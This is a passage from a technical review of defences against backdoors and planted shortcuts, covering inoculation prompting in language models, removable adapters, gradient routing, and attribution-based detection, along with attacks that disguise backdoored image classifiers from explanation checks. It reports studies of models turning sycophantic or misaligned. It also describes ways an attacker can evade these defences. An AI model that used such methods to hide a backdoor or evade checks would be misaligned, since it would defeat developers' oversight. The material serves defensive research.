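| None | Unusual | Reduced much less |

The third instruction is the most useful to a developer because it names neither the trigger nor the harm. It still correctly describes the attack as odd behaviour that follows an odd token. That description would be false if an attacker used a common feature as the trigger, such as the JSON formatting used against safety classifiers.

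The test favoured the defence in other ways. Half of the training examples were poisoned, whereas many backdoors need less than 1%. The test also measured misaligned answers to general questions, not insecure code. In separate experiments without a trigger, models trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" became much less misaligned but still wrote insecure code. A backdoor that targeted the code itself might therefore survive such an instruction.

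### How precise the description must be

The description does not always have to mention the trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction, which became the trigger. Without a defence, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when the trigger was present. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which mentions neither Hitler nor the formatting. Seven of them gave their name as Hitler in at most 1% of triggered answers, but the defence failed in one.

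This instruction was less effective against misalignment in general, reducing misaligned answers from 11% to 6%. It specifies the kind of behaviour, a change of character, whereas the vaguest instruction in Tan and colleagues' test refers only to "an unusual behaviour". This difference may explain why the instruction worked without describing the trigger, but the datasets and measures also differed.

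The effect of an instruction can depend as much on its exact wording as on its meaning. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which users proposed correct solutions to maths problems and the model agreed. This taught the model to agree with wrong solutions too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it far less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise but mostly did not reduce the agreement.

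In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers. Another copy trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. Any training instruction that mentioned owls prevented the increase, even one about hating them, but an instruction about loving birds did not. The deciding factor seems to have been the word "owl", which someone reading the number lists would have no reason to think of.

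The harm done by a wrong description depends on what it describes. When Wichers and colleagues used training instructions that asked for behaviour the training data did not contain, they found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks, though one model became worse at following instructions. A developer can therefore often guard against an attack that never happened without doing much harm to the model. A description that overlaps with the wanted behaviour is more harmful. When they trained a model on answers that were both playful and empathetic, using an instruction that asked for playfulness, it learned neither trait, probably because the playful answers it already gave under that instruction were also empathetic.

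### The instruction becomes a trigger

The unwanted behaviour becomes conditional on the instruction, so anyone who supplies the instruction after deployment may be able to bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on the models trained to adopt an unexpected character, excluding the one in which the defence had failed. When given both the training instruction and the original trigger, these models gave their name as Hitler nearly 100% of the time. The defence had suppressed the backdoor in ordinary use but made it more than three times as strong for someone who knew the instruction.

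An instruction didn't have to match the training instruction's exact wording to bring the name back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced the name in up to 90% of answers from some models and in none from others. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also produced it at substantial rates. When the training instruction was instead about answering as a famous person from the twentieth century might, only close copies of it worked. Dubiński and colleagues therefore treat these results as examples of what can happen, not as a pattern to expect.

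Models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" had the same problem. They gave misaligned answers when the researchers told them to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI", an instruction that caused no misalignment in an untrained model or one trained on secure code. A developer who filtered out the training instruction would not catch this.

Training a model on its own answers weakened the effect in one test. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 with an instruction to answer trivia questions wrongly, using either answers it had written under that instruction or another model's answers. When later given the same instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to general questions 12% of the time if trained on its own answers and 22% if trained on the other model's. The version trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under similar or opposite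 instructions. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not help.

Inoculation prompting can still be useful despite these findings. Anthropic has used it in production training, and *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced emergent misalignment from cheating on tasks by 75% to 90% there. But a developer who tests only with ordinary prompts will overestimate how much of the behaviour is gone.

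### Showing the model when not to misbehave

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, blame part of the problem on giving every training example the same instruction, because the model then never sees how it should behave without that instruction. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, needs a small subset of examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. These examples receive varied prompts that do not request the unwanted behaviour, including some that forbid it. All other examples receive the inoculation instruction.

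In the main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean, and the researchers repeated these until they made up 25% of training. They tested six pairs of traits on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one pair, the model had to learn to answer in French but not in capitals. In another, it had to learn financial terminology but not harmful financial advice. When prompts didn't request the unwanted trait, it appeared less often than with ordinary inoculation in all six cases. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples with the usual instruction helped less, so the varied prompts mattered too.

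The clean examples probably help by showing the model more precisely what the behaviour depends on, just as clean digits strengthened the backdoor in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues. The developer uses this effect to tie the behaviour only to the instruction.

Mistakes in choosing the clean subset matter mainly when they let in examples with the unwanted trait. When the researchers added such examples, the trait appeared much more often under ordinary prompts. Leaving clean examples out had little effect. An attacker would benefit from getting a poisoned example into the clean subset, because the example would lose its inoculation instruction and training would repeat it five times as often.

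Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tried to weaken the remaining trigger. Replacing half of the unwanted answers with clean versions roughly halved the unwanted behaviour under the inoculation instruction. In another version, the instruction applied only with a password, and clean examples showed the model how to behave when the password was wrong or missing. The correct password then produced the behaviour far more often than any of nine wrong passwords or three altered forms of the correct one. A company could remove the password from users' requests before they reach the model.

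### Supplying the behaviour with removable weights

Riché and colleagues replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and later remove. The method has three steps:

1. Train an inoculation adapter on examples that show only the unwanted behaviour.
2. Attach it with its weights frozen, and train a second adapter on the actual task data.
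3. Remove the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with the second one.

During the second step, the model already shows the unwanted behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the task adapter to learn it. After deployment, users cannot restore the inoculation adapter with a prompt.

The researchers compared the two methods in three setups where inoculation prompting was known to create unintended triggers. Their prompts negated the training instruction, copied its sentence structure, reused its keywords in a harmless sense, or referred to the subject of the training data. With inoculation prompting, the unwanted behaviour appeared under all four kinds of prompt. With the basic adapter, they found no new triggers. Two versions with gates, which vary the adapter's strength from one input to another, kept more of the wanted behaviour but introduced some triggers.

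An automated auditor then searched for other triggers in 20 conversations per model. The most harmful prompts it found did not make the adapter-trained models significantly more misaligned than a model without fine-tuning. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence, since a failed search doesn't prove that no trigger exists.

Adapters also work for behaviour that an instruction cannot produce, such as hate speech that a model refuses to write or a cipher it has not learned. In the cipher experiment, training with an instruction did not stop the model from learning the cipher, while training with an adapter largely did. But the adapter must contain the unwanted behaviour. A random adapter had no effect, and one trained on an unrelated behaviour was much less effective.

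The developer now expresses their knowledge through examples. Examples from a different source than the task data worked about as well as closely matched ones. But a developer who can write "an unusual token" in an instruction may not know what examples to collect for an unknown backdoor. The basic adapter also suppressed more of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did, and the averages over nine setups had wide confidence intervals.

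### Routing the behaviour to a removable part

An earlier method also puts unwanted learning in a part of the model that the developer can remove. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) used labels on the training data to determine which weights each example could change. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a simpler version that divides the weights into a removable part and the rest.

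| Training example | Weights used to compute the output | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Removable part |
| Labelled as wanted | All except the removable part | The rest |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero.

If the developer could label every unwanted example, deleting them would be simpler than routing. Routing is more useful when some labels are missing. Once the removable part can handle the labelled examples, it also helps with similar unlabelled ones, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn the same thing. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They removed the ability to predict stories about forests from a small model trained on children's stories. When some of the forest stories were unlabelled, routing removed more of this ability than deleting the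 labelled ones did, though the model also became worse at predicting other stories.

In a small reinforcement-learning experiment that comes closer to a backdoor, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move to one kind of square on a grid and avoid another. The developer could check only some squares, and the agent could tell which. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid the bad squares only where the developer could check. Routing let the researchers remove the part of the agent responsible for seeking bad squares, which also changed its behaviour where the developer couldn't check. With checks on only 5% of squares, routing did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as many.

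Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Reaching the same level of general knowledge took about 6% more computation. The removal was hard to reverse. Restoring the original performance took further training on 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 million for a model that had never trained on articles labelled as biology, and 13 million for one whose knowledge had been erased after training by a conventional method.

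To use routing against a planted shortcut, a developer would need to find and label at least some of the poisoned examples, whereas an instruction about an unusual token requires no labels. Absorption might cover the unlabeled ones if they share the same trigger, but these experiments removed broad subjects and skills, not a response to one rare pattern.

### An attacker who knows the instruction

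None of these experiments includes an attacker who chose the poisoned examples to get past the defence. Dubiński and colleagues come closest by using the exact training instruction after deployment, which an attacker who had learned it could also do. Dymkiewicz and colleagues did not search systematically for prompts that would defeat their method, and Riché and colleagues' auditor looked for weaknesses only in finished models.

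Keeping the instruction secret would give limited protection, because similar or even opposite wording can also activate the behaviour. Who can write the prompts matters more. Outsiders who can add only an email or a web page to the model's input may find it harder to reproduce the effect than someone who can set the model's main instructions.

A data-only attacker who knows the instruction could plant a pattern it doesn't describe. An experiment suggests this would work, since an instruction about Spanish did not stop the model from learning to write in capitals. For example, the attacker can use a common topic if the instruction mentions an unusual token, or plant a subtle preference for one company's products if the developer tells the model to be malicious.

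## Checking attributions after training, and attacks designed to pass the check

Most of the methods described so far act during training, so a developer who receives a finished network from an outside company can't use them. That developer can still compute the network's attributions and compare them with the allowed features. If a digit classifier's answer depends mainly on a corner of the image that no digit reaches, the network has probably learned a shortcut, even if no one has seen the trigger before.

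### The basic check

The check has four steps:

1. Run the network on an input and record its answer.
2. Calculate how much each input feature contributed to that answer.
3. Work out what share of the attribution falls on disallowed features.
4. If the share is too high, reject the input or flag the network for repair.

If $M_d$ is the attribution of feature $d$, and $A_d$ is 1 for a disallowed feature and 0 for an allowed one, the share is

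$$s = \frac{\sum_d A_d\,|M_d|}{\sum_d |M_d|}.$$

If 16 corner pixels of a 784-pixel digit image are disallowed, evenly spread attribution would give them about 2% of the total. The developer can run the check on trusted inputs and set the threshold above nearly all the shares measured on them. To repair a flagged network, they can fine-tune it on trusted data or blank the disallowed region of every future input.

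The check depends on how well the attribution method locates a trigger. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured this for nine methods. They planted backdoors in image classifiers, so they knew which pixels determined the answer. If $S^*$ is the set of trigger pixels and $S_k$ is the $k$% of pixels with the highest attribution, then

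$$\text{trigger recall} = \frac{|S_k \cap S^*|}{|S^*|}.$$

They also replaced the pixels in $S_k$ with those of the original image and measured how often the attack still succeeded. This tests the attribution method but is not a practical repair, because a developer does not have the clean original of a photograph that contains the trigger.

Methods that score each pixel separately generally located a half-transparent trigger better than methods that score coarse regions, such as Grad-CAM, but no method was best on all three datasets. Making the trigger more visible did not make it easier to locate. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because a network learns an obvious trigger with less fine adjustment of its weights. The share of poisoned training data had little effect.

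Gradient methods located triggers better when the researchers ignored the sign of the attributions, while the other methods were less consistent. Most methods also located triggers better when they explained the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities. A developer could therefore miss a trigger by using a suitable method with the wrong settings.

### Attributions inside the network

A check on input pixels works only if the input contains the trigger. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) tried to detect backdoors using only clean images. For each image, they calculated how much each neuron in a late layer contributed to a class that the network had not predicted. Neurons that contributed strongly across many clean images might belong to a backdoor, because neurons that respond to a trigger often also respond to ordinary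 images of the attacker's class.

They then forced the highest-ranked neurons to be very active, a few at a time, and recorded the network's accuracy. Accuracy typically collapsed after a few neurons if the network had a backdoor, but fell more gradually if it was clean. They trained a second network to distinguish the two patterns, using a large collection of classifiers, half of them with backdoors.

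On networks that read handwritten digits, this detector reached an AUC of 0.95. On three successively harder sets of traffic-sign networks from TrojAI, a US government benchmark, it reached 0.89, 0.75 and 0.72. A slightly different version, with an overall AUC of 0.73 on the second set, gave the following results for different kinds of backdoor in that set.

| Backdoor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Trigger is a polygon | 0.83 |
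| Trigger is a colour filter over the whole image | 0.65 |
| Trigger works on every class | 0.95 |
| Trigger works on two classes | 0.63 |
| Trigger works on one class | 0.55 |
| Poisoning rate in the upper half | 0.78 |
| Poisoning rate in the lower half | 0.62 |

An attacker who only wants to make stop signs unrecognisable can therefore reduce the detector's accuracy almost to chance. The detector also doesn't use the allowed features. Instead, it needs hundreds of example networks, and it may do worse on a kind of backdoor that those examples don't include.

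### Shortcuts the inspector doesn't know about

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied how well explanations reveal a shortcut when the person reading them doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In the training data, one class had a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background that served as a shortcut.

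To confirm that a network used the shortcut, they took images that it had not assigned to the shortcut's class $j$, added the shortcut, and measured

$$P\big(f(T(X,Z)) = j \;\big|\; f(X) \neq j\big).$$

This score is nearly the same as an attack success rate. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score stayed below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class.

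They then compared each network's attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the shortcut. Their similarity score is close to 0 for two random images. They treat scores from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and scores above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for input gradients.

| Task | Network uses the tag, image has the tag | Network uses no shortcut, image has the tag | Network uses the blur, image has the blur |
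|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 |

The maps usually highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they were nearly as likely to highlight it when the network did not. For dog breeds, the normal network's maps matched the tag better than those of the network that relied on it. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the network used it. The maps also failed to reveal the blurred background, which the researchers knew the network was using. The similarity never exceeded 0.35 for any of the four attribution methods tested.

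Two other kinds of explanation did somewhat better, but only when the inspector already suspected the shortcut. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, and it produced fewer false alarms than attribution maps, but it also had difficulty detecting the blur. The other kind lists the training images that most influenced an answer. The inspector can find a tag this way only by examining a tagged image and noticing that images in the list also have tags.

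Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median answers for classifiers that relied on a shortcut were as follows.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
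| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the classifier.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that explanations may contain useful information that people fail to notice. They replaced the human inspector with a classifier trained to tell from an explanation whether the network it came from used a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that did not, and kept 30 of each for the final test. The score was the classifier's accuracy, where guessing would get 50%.

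The networks identified simple shapes, and the shortcut was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. Using attribution maps, the classifier was right about 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98.7% of the time on the other. On the second dataset, it did almost as well with images from unrelated classes without the shortcut, whose maps showed nothing obvious to a person.

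This shows that a shortcut can leave traces throughout a network's explanations, but not that a developer could find an unknown one. Cardozo and colleagues trained the classifier using 70 networks that had the shortcut it was meant to detect, and a developer who could produce such networks would already know the shortcut. The two groups of networks had also trained on different images, so the classifier may have recognised some side effect of the training data instead of reliance on the shortcut.

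### What an allowed set adds

A developer with a list of allowed features can recognise an unfamiliar shortcut on an attribution map, which is an advantage over the people in Adebayo and colleagues' study. Any large attribution outside the bones of the hand is suspicious, so the developer doesn't have to guess that the shortcut is a hospital tag.

An attribution map can reveal a shortcut only if the image contains it. If a model relies on a tag in X-rays, for example, the map of an X-ray without the tag can't highlight it. A planted trigger is normally absent from the developer's test images, so the developer has to run the check on inputs after deployment, when an attacker has to present the trigger to use it.

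Running the check on every input can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose one photograph in 10,000 contains a trigger, and the check flags 95% of photographs with triggers and 5% of ordinary ones. In 10,000 photographs, it will flag about 500 ordinary ones and usually the one with the trigger. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more triggers, and the results for the normal networks above suggest that the scores of ordinary and triggered photographs can overlap heavily.

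Automatically comparing the attribution map with the allowed set also can't detect a trigger inside the allowed region, such as a yellow square on a stop sign when the developer has allowed the whole sign. A person looking at the map might notice the square.

### Why attribution and prediction can come apart

The check is reliable only if features with little attribution had little influence on the answer, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. The pair of neurons described earlier responds to a trigger but has zero slope on the triggered image, so the input gradient gives the trigger no attribution.

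Integrated gradients, another attribution method, adds up the slope along a path from a blank input to the real one. It correctly credits the trigger with the whole change in this case. But it has to divide the credit when several features act together. Suppose that the output is the product of a trigger $s$ and nine legitimate features $t_1,\dots,t_9$, all of which rise from 0 to 1 along the path. The trigger's share is

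$$\int_0^1 a^9\,da = \frac{1}{10}.$$

A check with a threshold of 20% would pass this input, even though the output drops to zero without the trigger. The attribution isn't wrong, since each legitimate feature is as necessary as the trigger, but the developer wanted to know whether the output depends on the trigger.

Many settings of a large network's weights produce the same predictions but different attributions, and anyone who controls training can choose among them. An attribution penalty uses this freedom to move attribution away from a shortcut. The comparison by Dembinsky and colleagues showed that such a penalty can improve the attributions more than the behaviour. An attacker can use the same freedom to hide a shortcut.

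### Models trained to look innocent

In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) trained networks in which a trigger manipulated the explanation map. In one version, the trigger changed only the map. In another, it changed both the answer and the map, which pointed an analyst to an irrelevant part of the image. In the version they call "full disguise", the trigger changed the answer but kept the map close to a clean network's map for the same image.

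The experiments used CIFAR-10, with a small square covering 1.6% of the image as the trigger. The fully disguised networks gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.8% of triggered images. Their accuracy on ordinary images was between 90.9% and 91.9%, compared with 91.9% before the attack. The disguise worked for three kinds of attribution, although maps based on plain gradients matched their targets less closely than the others.

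Noppel and colleagues then tested the disguised networks against SentiNet, a defence that uses Grad-CAM to find suspicious regions of an input. SentiNet cuts out the suspicious region, pastes it onto clean images and measures how often their classification changes. It also pastes the same shape filled with noise, to see how much of the effect comes from covering part of the image. A trigger should change the classification of many more images than a piece of an ordinary object would.

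| | Ordinary backdoor | Disguised backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between highlighted region and trigger | up to about 66% | almost none |
| Accuracy at separating triggered from clean inputs | at least 97% | at most 66.4% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. SentiNet failed because it pasted the wrong region. The researchers report that Februus, another defence that uses attributions to locate the trigger, also failed.

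They also attacked an Android malware detector, using ten rarely seen web addresses as the trigger. The detector classified all malware with these addresses as benign. An analyst who asked for the ten most important features would have seen almost exactly the ten harmless ones the attacker had chosen. The trigger only added features to the app, so a monotone detector would have scored the app at least as malicious as before, whatever the explanation showed.

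A network trained to fool one attribution method usually did not fool the others, apart from some carry-over between Grad-CAM and a related method. An attacker could try to fool several methods at once, which Noppel and colleagues consider feasible but did not test. The attack also changed the network's weights more than an ordinary backdoor did, but a developer can measure that change only with a trustworthy earlier copy of the network.

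### Hiding a trigger by changing only the data

Noppel and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls training. An attacker who controls only the data cannot change the developer's training objective to reward a particular explanation, so these experiments don't show that poisoned data alone could fully disguise an attack.

Such an attacker can still pick a shortcut that attribution methods handle badly. Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks in the ordinary way on altered images, and the blurred background barely showed up in the attribution maps. However, they applied each shortcut to a whole class, and networks might learn a rarer blur less reliably. Sikka and colleagues' detector did poorly on colour filters, triggers limited to one class and low poisoning rates, which suggests further options for an attacker, who can choose all three through the data.

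Other detectors rely on poisoned examples forming a separate group in the network's internal representations. Attackers have adapted to this too, and Yang and colleagues cite Adap-Blend, a variant of the blended-image trigger designed to be less conspicuous in those representations. The attacker needs to know which regularity the detector relies on, but not the developer's threshold. None of these choices lets an attacker who controls only the training data dictate what an attribution map shows, but each can make the map less informative.

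### Repairing a disguised network

In *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024) proposed a defence against disguised networks that needs no retraining. It concerns batch normalization, a common component of image classifiers that keeps the activity of each channel (one filter's output across the image) within a standard range. A finished network does this using averages stored during training, then applies a learned scale and offset. The researchers compared networks before and after the attack and concluded that it works partly through the learned scale and offset.

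Their defence discards the learned and stored values. For each channel $c$, it computes the mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ of the activity $X_c$ over the images being processed at that moment, and uses

$$\hat X_c = \frac{X_c - \mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%. It also brought most explanations of triggered images much closer to those of a clean network.

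The results depended on which attribution method the attacker tried to fool. When the attacker targeted Grad-CAM or the related method, accuracy on triggered images recovered to between 83% and 89%. When the attacker targeted the plain gradient, accuracy reached only 41% to 75%. On a set of German traffic signs, the defence eliminated the attack in five of six cases. In the sixth, a full disguise aimed at plain gradients, the attack still succeeded 57% of the time.

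In practice, the defence works best on batches of more than five images, and the result for one image then depends on the others in its batch. The defence doesn't apply to networks without batch normalization, although Kadir and colleagues found that the attack works on those too. They leave defending such networks to future work. They argue that an attacker who tried to avoid the learned values would often lower accuracy on clean data and so risk discovery. That offers little protection if the developer doesn't reliably know what accuracy to expect.

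### Other inputs that activate the backdoor

A developer whose check has exposed a trigger may try to remove it by fine-tuning the network on triggered images with correct labels. The March 2026 paper *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tested whether other inputs could still activate the backdoor after such a repair. It starts from the average effect of the trigger on a layer inside the network,

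$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert},$$

where $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ are the layer's average activity on triggered and clean images. Shifting a clean image's internal representation along $d$ raised the probability of the attacker's class from about 7% to about 90% before it had gone two thirds of the way to the triggered representation. Any change to the input that produces a similar shift could therefore act as a trigger.

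The researchers searched for such changes separately for each image, limiting them to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 networks that two existing defences had repaired.

| Repair | Success of the original trigger | Success of the alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|
| BAN, which fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons | 8–21% | 74–87% |
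| Neural Attention Distillation | 7–10% | 63–85% |

The original trigger's success rate had fallen roughly to chance for ten classes, so a developer who tested only that trigger would have declared the network repaired. Training on the alternative triggers with correct labels didn't solve the problem either, because for most attacks a new search found more alternative triggers.

Only a comparison with a clean network can show how much of this success is due to the backdoor, because small, specially computed changes can push ordinary networks into a chosen class too. The search favours changes along $d$, but on a repaired network this is only suggestive evidence of the backdoor's role. The attacker also needs access to the network and must compute a new pattern for every image, which is much harder than sticking the same yellow square on any stop sign.

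Even so, the result is a reason to retrain the network rather than patch it. If the developer has the training data and the trigger lies outside the allowed features, they can train a new network without the disallowed input instead of having to find and erase every pattern that activates the backdoor.

### Changing the disallowed features directly

The most direct way to find out whether an answer depends on a disallowed feature is to change the feature. With $m$ again as the mask of disallowed pixels, the developer can replace the disallowed part of an input $x$ with the same part of a randomly chosen trusted image $x'$ and measure how often the answer changes:

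$$c(x) = P_{x'}\big[f\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot x'\big) \neq f(x)\big].$$

Swapping the corner of a digit image removes any trigger there, so the answer should usually change if the corner held a trigger and rarely change otherwise. The disguise used by Noppel and colleagues does not hide the trigger from this test if the square lies in the disallowed region, because their networks classify about 91% of images correctly without the square and the attacker needs the square to change the answer.

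The developer can also paste the disallowed part of a suspicious input onto trusted images. If the model's predictions for many of them change to the same class, the pasted region probably contains a trigger. SentiNet uses the same test but selects the region with an attribution map. Here the developer's mask selects it, so an attacker can't misdirect the test by manipulating the map. Adebayo and colleagues used a similar intervention to establish which of their networks really relied on a shortcut.

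Interventions can also give misleading results. A stop sign pasted into a new background may look unlike anything in the training data, and the network may change its answer for that reason alone. The developer should compare $c(x)$ with its usual value on trusted inputs and use several kinds of replacement. Like the attribution check, an intervention before deployment can't reveal an unknown trigger. For a small network, the certificates described earlier can cover every pattern within the masked pixels, but for larger networks the developer has to test inputs as they arrive.

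Attribution is still useful for deciding where to intervene, especially when the allowed features are properties that a mask can't separate. Using several attribution methods makes a shortcut harder to disguise, because a disguise that works against one method usually fails against the others. But disagreement between methods is only a weak warning, because they also disagree about networks that haven't been tampered with, and an attacker who knows which methods the developer uses can train against all of them.

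Controlling the training process limits the attacker more. A developer who trains the network on their own machines with trusted code can prevent anyone else from rewarding it for innocent-looking explanations, and can mask or replace the disallowed features before the network learns from them.
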